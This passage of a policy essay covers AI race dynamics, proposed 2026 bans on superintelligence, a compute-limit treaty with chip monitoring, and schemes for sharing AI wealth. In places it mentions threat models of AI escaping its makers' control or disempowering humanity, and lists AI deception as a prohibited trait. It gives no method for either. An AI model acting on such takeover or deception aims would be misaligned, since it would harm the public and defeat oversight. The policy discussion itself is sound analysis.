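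For example, two teams might have abilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both known to everyone, and full enmity between them. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.3, and the follower could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The follower would then have almost a 20% chance of a safy victory, whereas losing would give it nothing. To be sure of winning, the leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At that level, the follower couldn't overtake it even by dropping all precautions.

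With enmity at 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. The follower could still overtake by cutting its safety to 0.3, but losing would give it the same payoff, since half of 0.6 is also 0.3. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when teams' abilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If teams don't know even their own ability, each chooses a safety level of 1 ÷ (number of teams × enmity), again capped at 1.

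| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everybody knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risk rises with more teams, more enmity between them and, less obviously, more knowledge of where every team stands. A team that knows it has a long lead can be careful, but most leads are short, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety sharply. The risk falls when skill matters more than haste. For two hostile teams with full information, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 23% if abilities ranged from 0 to 4.

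These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic. The model also assumes that safety work can only put a team at a disadvantage. But a company can't sell a system that ignores customers' instructions, so some safety work also helps it compete. And the advice to have fewer teams conflicts with the advice to prevent coups by keeping the best AI in many hands.

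The most important omission is binding promises between the teams. Suppose the teams with abilities of 0.8 and 0.5 could both commit to full safety and check that the other had done so. The leader would still win, now with no risk of disaster. A fully hostile follower would be no worse off, because it was going to lose anyway, and a less hostile one would gain. Knowing a rival's ability makes the race more dangerous, but an enforceable and verifiable agreement on safety could remove the danger without changing the winner.

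### Drastic measures, held in reserve

Bostrom and colleagues want the world to be capable of *conditional stabilization*, which means being able to take whatever drastic measures are needed to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise result from a failure to coordinate. The measures they mention are a singleton, intensive surveillance of the whole world, and strict suppression of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge. Because most people would object to any of these in ordinary times, the proposal applies only when catastrophe is the alternative.

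Even if a surveillance network is meant to be used only under certain conditions, it has to be built beforehand, and a network that can find secret laboratories can also be used to find dissidents. Suppose it lowered the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points and raised the chance of lasting tyranny by two. It would be worth having for anyone who thinks tyranny is less than one and a half times as bad as the catastrophe. Some people would consider tyranny worse than that, and nobody knows the real percentages.

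It is also unclear who would decide that the condition had been met. Waiting for proof may mean acting too late, but if suspicion is enough, a government could use it as an excuse to take emergency powers. Requiring several rival states to agree would make abuse harder but would also slow action. Bostrom and colleagues suggest some less dangerous preparations, such as solving present-day coordination problems partly for practice and using international forums to discuss hypothetical ones.

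Supporters of a ban think the condition has effectively been met. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit anyone in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence, and it would pause work on advanced AI. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed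 and had set clear rules.

After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve (the "corporate death penalty"). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before the full text, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

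According to the summary, the department would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. This is sensible if inspectors find a dangerous model that is stored but not running. But the department might not be able to destroy a running system as capable as the sponsors fear, so the ban depends almost entirely on acting before such a system exists.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder AI rules. If it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

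Casar has already suggested something narrower. On 6 November, the day after METR published its findings about the pace of research at Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He has since said that a "skinny bill" on RSI alone might win some Republican votes, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Such a bill would bring him close to Narayanan's position on AI that builds its successors unaided.

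### Where superintelligence begins in law

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, by performance and by danger. In the Sanders and Casar summary, the performance definition covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. But in news reports on the introduced bill, Fortune and Roll Call write "exceeds", and Stan describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors may have dropped the word "match" between the summary and the bill, which would narrow the performance definition considerably.

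| Definition | Does it cover AI that equals human experts at everything? | Does it cover AI that beats people at most tasks but fails at some? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues: general AI that greatly outstrips human abilities | No | Probably not |
| Scher and colleagues: AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks | No | No |
| Sanders and Casar's summary: AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range | Yes | Yes |
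| The introduced bill, as Stan describes it: AI that beats people in most domains or tasks | No | Yes |

A definition of superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people also covers human-level AI. It may even cover models on sale today. These already beat experts on hard science questions, and a prosecutor could argue that physics, law, translation and programming make up a broad range. A defence lawyer would answer that the same models can't learn a new job as an ordinary employee does. The court would then have to decide which human to use for comparison, since a model that outperforms the average person at chemistry may still be worse than a good chemist.

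The narrowest definition has the opposite weakness. If a law covered only AI that was better than people at every cognitive task, a developer could escape it by leaving its system bad at one of them. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their limits in computing operations and using their definition to explain what they fear.

The definition by danger covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This is much closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Testers can measure some of the abilities involved, such as hacking or persuasion, and someone must then judge whether together they would be enough to do it. "Undermining" is also so vague that a hostile administration might apply it to a chatbot that criticised the president.

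Both definitions describe what a finished system can do, but a ban has to stop developers before they finish one. A regulator could require periodic tests during training and halt the run if the results were alarming. Such tests would help if abilities grew smoothly, but Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A model can also become more capable after training if its developer gives it better tools or more computing time for each answer.

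Computing power is easier to measure in advance, and the bill uses it to set the threshold for the pause. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 4 × 10²² in five years, far below the threshold.

The bill also prohibits systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The text lists six such traits, by Reason magazine's count. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and others include deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, even inside a company.

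This makes the ban enforceable early, but it also covers existing systems. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, notes that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, frontier laboratories already possess what the bill prohibits. The deception trait could cover even more systems, since almost any chatbot will lie if asked. The criminal penalties also apply to recklessness, so a developer could go to prison for ignoring an obvious risk of producing such a trait, even without intending to produce it.

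Some supporters welcome this breadth because they want frontier development to stop. But it mostly removes the distinction between a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI, because a system with a precursor trait would stay illegal after the pause ended, whatever rules the department wrote. A narrower law against AI that runs AI research without human direction would be easier to defend, though someone would still have to decide how much human direction is enough.

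The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a less drastic bill sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley, would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Other proposals also aim to slow development without banning it.

Britain has its own prohibition bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It is a private member's bill, and these seldom pass without government support. The argument for it relied more on sovereignty than the American argument did, describing superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

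The two bills share an aim, but a British ban would reach fewer of the leading developers, because the three with the strongest public models are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, but Google could move the work. The British bill would therefore matter mainly as an example to other countries, and ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

### An agreement to postpone superintelligence

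National bans do not end the race between countries. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They propose an agreement that both countries would lead and eventually extend to nearly every other state. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern it.

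The agreement would limit new training by the number of computing operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The top limit is a tenth of the American bill's threshold for its pause and a hundredth of the one in New York's RAISE Act. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already behind the frontier in late 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train an equivalent model in the same way. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

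To check compliance, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would verify that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They would need regular physical access until someone develops tamper-resistant monitoring that works on the chip.

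Sixteen of these chips, running continuously at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size poses little threat today. But if training methods kept improving threefold a year, then after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than a month. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better methods, although they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, or around two years of ordinary progress.

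Research is much harder to inspect than chips. The proposal relies on few people being able to do it, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so that governments could interview and watch them. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research. But ideas are easy to hide, and a cheating state could employ its researchers inside its intelligence service.

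If a country openly broke the agreement, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project by other means. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to make similar threats of sabotage, but under the agreement everyone would know the rules in advance. The halt could last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might require years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

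Scher and colleagues identify several ways the plan could fail. A member might run a covert project, a country might refuse to join, or another approach to AI might need so few chips that tracking them becomes pointless. Because the plan leaves existing chips in place, a country could also abandon the agreement and soon start training, whereas rebuilding an industry that had dismantled its chips and factories might take a decade or more. If leaders suspected a secret project abroad, they might decide that racing again was safer than complying with the agreement.

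AI progress since the proposal has also weakened it. The proposal controls training but leaves people free to run existing models, which works only if those models can't do much AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues say the halt should come before models reach that point, because otherwise governments would also have to control how people use them, which would be far more intrusive. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision. A treaty signed now would probably need to restrict use from the start, at least for the most capable models.

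### For and against a ban

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or higher if someone develops AI that outperforms people at every task. Governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This comparison is a persuasive argument for taking the risk seriously, but engineers calculate the nuclear figures from known parts and past failures, whereas the 10% is a guess by people who disagree widely.

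Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes their statement to support a bill that would prohibit the construction of new AI data centres. It also quotes an earlier open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

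Some people inside the companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the American bill. Scholz, speaking personally, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome on the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", Fortune reported. It is unclear from their support how common the view is among their colleagues.

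Opponents have different reasons. Schlangen objects on principle to punishing developers for what their systems might do before any harm has occurred. That is a good rule for most technologies, but it works only if the law can respond after the harm. Donald Trump does not want the United States to fall behind China. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said of the contest with China that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That is untrue if superintelligence is likely to escape its makers' control, but if they can control it, he may be right, and a ban that bound only Americans would be a serious mistake. Casar says some people in the industry object to a compulsory domestic pause because they fear falling behind. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements.

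Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, takes the danger seriously but withheld his endorsement. In Roll Call he praised the sponsors for confronting the issue but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal. Narayanan and Kapoor have a more fundamental objection, since they expect drastic controls to do damage themselves if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

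A halt would also concentrate power in the governments that enforced it. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That is a fair answer to people who prefer an unregulated race, but it is less convincing against those who would license developers, break up their power and use the most intrusive monitoring only if needed.

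Delay would also lead to deaths if superintelligence would cure diseases. About 62 million people die each year. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive today means roughly 820 million expected deaths, or about 13 years' worth. If a safe superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths, and a halt removed the whole 10% risk, a halt of up to about 26 years would prevent more expected deaths among people now living than it caused. If the halt removed only half the risk, the limit would be about 13 years. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer halt, as long as it made extinction less likely.

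## Sharing the wealth and compensating for the risk

If governments don't ban superintelligence, the companies that build it will put everyone at risk, and most of the profits will go to their shareholders. Three arguments support sharing the gains more widely. They rest on different moral premises, so they lead to different conclusions about who should receive a share and how large it should be.

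| Argument | Moral premise | Who should receive a share | What determines its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | People who endanger others owe them something in return | Everyone exposed to the risk | How large the risk was |
| Insurance | None beyond self-interest and a dislike of gambling | Everyone who might have won | Each party's chance of winning |
| Abundance | A little concern for others is enough | Everyone, and perhaps animals | How cheaply the owners can provide a good life |

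### Payment for an imposed risk

Courts usually make people pay for harm after it happens. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that policymakers also consider compensating people for the *chance* of harm, especially where nobody could pay afterwards. They call this the Risk Compensation Principle. They think policymakers often overlook such risks outside AI too.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 1% risk of killing everyone and that a life is worth $1 million:

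expected loss per person = 0.01 × $1 million = $10,000

expected loss for eight billion people = $80 trillion

That is about as much as the whole world produced in 2017. The total depends as much on the value assigned to a life as on the size of the risk. Economists often infer this value from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Their estimates for rich countries tend to be nearer $10 million, which would raise the total to $800 trillion. Their estimates for poor countries are lower, because people there accept danger for less money. If developers paid market prices, the girl in Azerbaijan would receive less than a Californian for the same risk. Paying them equally requires the further premise that their lives count equally.

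No company could pay $80 trillion in advance, but it could promise to pay if all went well, and a successful superintelligence might make that easy. The promised amount would have to be slightly larger, about $10,100 per person, because the company would pay in only 99% of cases. But an advance charge that depended on the risk would give developers a strong reason to be careful, because cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save $8 trillion. A share of later profits gives them no such reason, because a company that took large risks and succeeded would owe no more than one that took every precaution.

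People disagree about whether payment can make an imposed risk acceptable. Someone who judges policies by their effect on welfare can say yes, provided that the money and other benefits leave each person better off on average than if nobody had built the system. Someone who thinks people have a right to refuse mortal danger will say no, just as a surgeon can't operate on a stranger without permission, even if the surgeon pays them afterwards. Market prices for risk don't help settle this, because they come from workers who could turn the job down. They also apply only to small risks, since a miner who accepts $10,000 for a 1% risk of death would not accept $1 million for certain death.

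Driving is a good counterexample to the strict view of rights. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking or paying them, and most people accept this because nearly everyone benefits from roads. So a share in the benefits can help to justify a small risk. It is much less clear that a share can justify a risk of extinction, which would also prevent all future generations from existing. The more defensible position is that developers who take the risk owe people a share, but offering one doesn't give them permission to take the risk.

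Developers might reply that superintelligence would compensate everyone anyway, by curing diseases and making goods cheap. It is fair to count a cure as compensation, but only for people who can get it. Bostrom and colleagues give some support for counting such benefits, warning that a rule that charges innovators for the dangers they create but ignores the benefits to others could discourage useful experiments and give worse incentives than no rule at all.

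### A deal before anyone has won

The insurance argument relies on *diminishing marginal utility* rather than on fairness. Each extra dollar matters less to people who already have more, so $10,000 can change a poor family's life while a billionaire might not notice it.

Suppose five countries each have a 20% chance of building the first superintelligence, and the winner takes all the gains. Suppose too that the value of a share to a country is the square root of that share. A guaranteed 20% share is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.2. Both options bring the same wealth on average, but the guaranteed share is worth more than twice as much to the country. Each country should prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to the gamble, because √0.04 is also 0.2.

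The philosopher John Rawls asked which rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some of this ignorance is real in the case of superintelligence, because nobody is sure who will build it, where or when. This uncertainty makes redistributing some of the gains attractive to most parties.

The veil gets thinner as one competitor pulls ahead. The table continues the example, with the four other countries sharing the remaining chance equally.

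| Favourite's chance of winning | Smallest certain share the favourite would accept | Smallest share the other four would accept, in total | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 69% |
| 80% | 64% | 1% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An agreement to share the wealth works as insurance only while nobody knows who will win. Afterward, the winner no longer needs insurance and would be giving money away. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. By December 2026, there was already less uncertainty about who would win than in 2018, since the three leading companies were all American.

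The square root is a convenient assumption that won't fit every party. A government that cares mainly about dominating its rivals may see little value in a fifth of the gains and prefer to gamble. The argument also doesn't help people who had no chance of winning. In the model, their country would accept a share of zero, so the United States and China could make a deal that benefits them both and leaves out Azerbaijan. The case for giving Azerbaijanis a share has to rest on the arguments from compensation and abundance.

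A deal is worth little if the winner can ignore it, and courts can enforce one only against a winner that still obeys them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a first project that could quickly automate the economy, build an army and disarm every other military power. The project would then decide for itself whether to give any power back.

Handing over something valuable before the result is known is safer than promising to pay later. A company's later leaders can break a promise by doing nothing, but if the company has already given away shares, they would have to take them back. Partners can also keep some means of retaliation. For example, they could insist that some of the data centres be located on their territory, where they could seize them, or that AI hardware contain a remote switch that works only when enough partners agree to use it. Such safeguards have to be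 in place early, because a developer that is already far ahead has no reason to accept them.

### When generosity costs almost nothing

The argument from abundance is about price. Bostrom and colleagues consider a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth, together with very good healthcare and entertainment, and ask how rich the world would have to be to pay for it with 5% of its output. They use the 2018 population of 7.6 billion:

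7.6 billion × $40,000 = $304 trillion a year

$304 trillion ÷ 0.05 = about $6,000 trillion, or $6 quadrillion

World output in 2017 was about $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for differences in prices between countries. It would therefore have to grow by a factor of about 50 to 75, or roughly six doublings (2⁶ is 64). That year, 5% of output at market rates would have given each person only about $530.

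Over the past century, output per person has doubled about every 35 years, a pace at which six doublings take 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month, so the same growth could take six years or six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a century of progress in a decade, which is much slower than Hanson's range. If output per person kept up with technology, that decade would bring about three doublings, and 5% of output would then pay each person between $4,000 and $6,000 a year. Paying each person $40,000 would take between a third and a half of world output. If growth is slower, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the $40,000 income is a distant prospect. Reaching it would also take more growth if the population rose or if digital minds had a claim to support.

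Such cases are the basis for epsilon-magnanimity, the aim that generosity should never fall to zero, especially among whoever controls the wealth. Suppose 0.1% of output is enough to give everyone an excellent life. One policy guarantees that 0.1%, while another has an even chance of giving 10% or nothing. The second policy gives fifty times as much on average, but the guarantee is still better because the first 0.1% ends poverty and the rest buys luxuries, while the gamble leaves everyone poor half the time.

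The share needed depends on the size of the economy. In the $6 quadrillion economy, 0.1% would give each person only about $800 a year. For 0.1% to provide $40,000 each, output would have to reach about $300 quadrillion, which takes another five or six doublings. Until then, it matters a great deal whether the rich give 0.1% or 5%, so epsilon-magnanimity could be much too modest at the beginning of the transition, even though it is good advice for the end.

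The argument's main attraction is that its moral premise is very weak. A ruler who is unsure whether there is any duty to help the poor could pay a tiny sum in case there is. The same reasoning applies to other causes, such as helping wild animals, that need few resources and that people object to only because of the cost. But even this weak premise doesn't hold for some people, such as a dictator who wants citizens to be poor because poverty keeps them obedient. Growth won't make such a dictator generous, because the objection isn't to the cost.

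### Why jobs policy today is different

Bostrom and colleagues think the case for a basic income would be stronger after superintelligence than it is now. Today, a government would have to tax workers heavily to pay for a large basic income, which would reduce the reward for working, and the income itself would make it easier to stop. If many people worked less, the country would produce less and have less to share. People could stop working without much loss of output if machines did nearly all the work.

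Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Governments have usually had to trade equality against growth, but he suspects that powerful AI could produce both very fast growth and extreme inequality, and that the combination might be hard to undo. The difficulty would then be sharing the gains, which governments could do with a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Heavy taxes on AI profits may still lead companies to build their data centres in other countries, even if governments no longer have to worry about discouraging people from working.

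The transition will fall somewhere between these two situations, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* tries to plan for it in stages. If American unemployment is around 5%, it proposes ordinary measures such as training grants and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. At 10%, it would give priority to larger unemployment benefits. Only at unprecedented levels would it turn to replacing income for a large part of the workforce, and Anthropic says it is less certain what would work then. This order is sensible because a basic income would be most expensive while the economy still needed workers. But unemployment measures job losses, so a plan based on it takes little account of who bore the risk of extinction and no account of what the winners promised beforehand.

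### Public stakes in AI companies

The largest proposal of 2026 is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), it would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of the biggest American AI companies. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI business. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold and vote the shares. At June 2026 valuations, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and paying out 5% a year would give each American just over $1,000 annually.

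The bill would insure Americans well, because the public would own half of every leading company before anyone knew which one would win. It would compensate people for the risk much less well. An American would need nearly ten years to collect the illustrative $10,000, and people in other countries, who face the same risk, would get nothing. Paying every American $40,000 a year would take a fund of about $270 trillion, so the bill can't deliver abundance unless the companies grow about fortyfold. It would also give politicians votes in all the leading AI companies at once, which matters to anyone worried about the concentration of power.

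Fortune (2026) reported that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported transferring half the companies' stock. Some executives and politicians who would probably oppose Sanders's bill accept the principle behind it. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump was also exploring government stakes in AI companies in June. Moon (2026), in Engadget, cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a 5% stake. A stake of that size would pay each American about $100 a year, assuming the valuations in Sanders's estimate and the same payout rate.

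OpenAI had already called for a public wealth fund in an April paper that also proposed taxes on automated labour and safety nets that start automatically, according to The Next Web (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* notes that the fund would benefit every citizen, including people with no investments. But OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", which does not commit the company to any of them.

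Altman and Musk have also suggested payments without ownership. *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (Axios, 2026) reported that Altman now prefers "universal basic compute", a share of AI's productive power, to a fixed cash income. Musk wants the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income". A share of computing power would rise in value as AI improved, but people would have to be able to sell it to buy food.

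Most of these plans cover only Americans. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend system instead. Such a system fits the compensation argument best because the risk is global, but it needs a government willing to send money to people who can't vote for it.

### Promises to give away a windfall

A company can commit itself without waiting for a legislature. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. The rate would rise with profits measured as a share of world output:

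| Yearly profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It then owes 1% of the next $2.41 trillion, or $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

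O'Keefe and colleagues gave the company a 1% chance of ever earning so much. After discounting for the long wait, they put the expected cost of signing in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donation of 2015. Their legal argument also depends on this low expected cost, because American courts judge a company's decision by what its managers could expect at the time. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005 that later brought him more than $5 billion, which was acceptable because the options were worth far less when granted.

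The clause rests almost entirely on the insurance argument, so it has become harder to sell as success has come closer. If the chance of a windfall were 20% instead of 1%, the expected cost would be $13 billion, even with the same long wait, and managers would find that harder to justify to shareholders. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more optimistic. In their model of competition between AI companies, signing often benefits the companies, particularly when the competition is dangerous, and they seldom want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. But a company that has already won may act differently from one that has only learned that a rival is ahead.

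Unlike an American wealth fund, the clause could send money abroad, so it could compensate everyone who bore the risk. But it would not adjust the payment to the size of that risk. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would use accounting tricks or contractual loopholes to avoid paying, and they accept that taxes might be better if politicians could agree on them.

Looser promises already exist. Fortune (2026) reported in January that, according to Amodei, all of Anthropic's cofounders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth. That would be far more than epsilon if Anthropic won, but the donors would choose who received it, and the pledge would do nothing if another company won.

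### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI under government rules. People could insure themselves by buying shares, which would be open to investors from every country, including rival governments. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes.

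Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare shareholder ownership with a national project. The coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. It is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world. It would be 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans, because the other 95.8% of the world would own nothing. Both figures are very high, and the comparison assumes that ownership of AI companies is spread as widely as ownership of companies in general. Founders and early investors often keep large stakes, so the real gap may be smaller or even reversed.

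Open investment works well as insurance. A Chinese pension fund that owned part of the winning American company would share in the profits, and Bostrom thinks this might slightly reduce the pressure to race. But it doesn't compensate people for the risk, because those who buy shares at the market price get nothing extra for the danger, and those with no savings can't buy any unless a government or charity buys them on their behalf.

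Bostrom relies on taxes and at least one slightly generous winner to give everyone abundance. If someone had 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1%, each person now alive could have about ten solar systems. Bostrom admits that people and states might behave differently after such a change, and that wealth on this scale might never arrive.

The promise to investors also conflicts with other ways of sharing. A pledge against confiscation would make shareholders more secure, but it would rule out Sanders's 50% tax and could make it harder to raise money for a large basic income. In a later preface, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" and says he does not have great confidence in it.

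### Who controls the payments

A basic income can be generous and still leave people dependent on whoever pays it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that produce the income. Philanthropy gives them none. With a basic income, citizens can only vote for the politicians who tax the companies. A wealth fund adds shareholder votes, but the state casts them. Under *universal basic capital*, people own shares themselves, so the state no longer stands between them and the companies.

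The proposal at the far end of the ranking, which Trammell and Ho include mainly to illustrate the principle, is for each citizen to own some valuable equipment with a "kill switch" that could shut it down. People without jobs could then switch off their equipment, much as workers strike by withdrawing their labour. But a hacker or an angry minority could also use the switches to shut down a power station.

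Kulveit and colleagues worry that people who depend on the state may be neglected once it no longer needs their work. Trammell and Ho answer that rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, such as the elderly and the disabled. This is evidence against the bleakest forecasts. But pensioners have votes, paid taxes for decades and have children who still work, while a population that the economy no longer needed might eventually have only its votes. Owning shares therefore offers more security than receiving a yearly payment, though people could lose that security by selling their shares or investing badly, and a government that controls the army can confiscate shares too.

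Even if payments are secure, some things will stay scarce. Machines can make more food and medicine but not more land in central London, and only one person can own the best house in a village. In the $6 quadrillion economy, the average income would be about $790,000, so someone living on $40,000 would have a twentieth of the average. That person could compete for land roughly as well as someone on $530 a year could in 2017. If rents rose with average incomes, the $40,000 might not cover a home in any popular city. Governments could respond by taxing land and sharing the revenue, or by providing housing directly.

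## Digital minds, population growth and voting rights

A guaranteed income for everyone is affordable only if the number of people entitled to it grows slowly. A fast-growing human population can double in twenty-five years, but the number of running copies of a program can double as quickly as someone can copy the files and find computers to run them on. If some software had interests that matter morally, governments would have to decide how to protect it, how much of it anyone may create and whether it can vote.

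Bostrom and colleagues list ways in which digital minds may differ from biological ones. Five of them cause most of the trouble for policy.

| Property | Problem it creates |
|---|---|
| Cheap, exact copying | Benefits and votes given to each person go mostly to whoever makes the most copies |
| Variable speed | A working day, a prison sentence or a waiting period has no fixed length |
| Editable goals | An owner can make a mind agree to anything |
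| No visible body | Mistreatment can happen inside a computer without anyone noticing |
| Possibly unlimited lifespan | Support payments and political power may never end |

### Whether software can have interests

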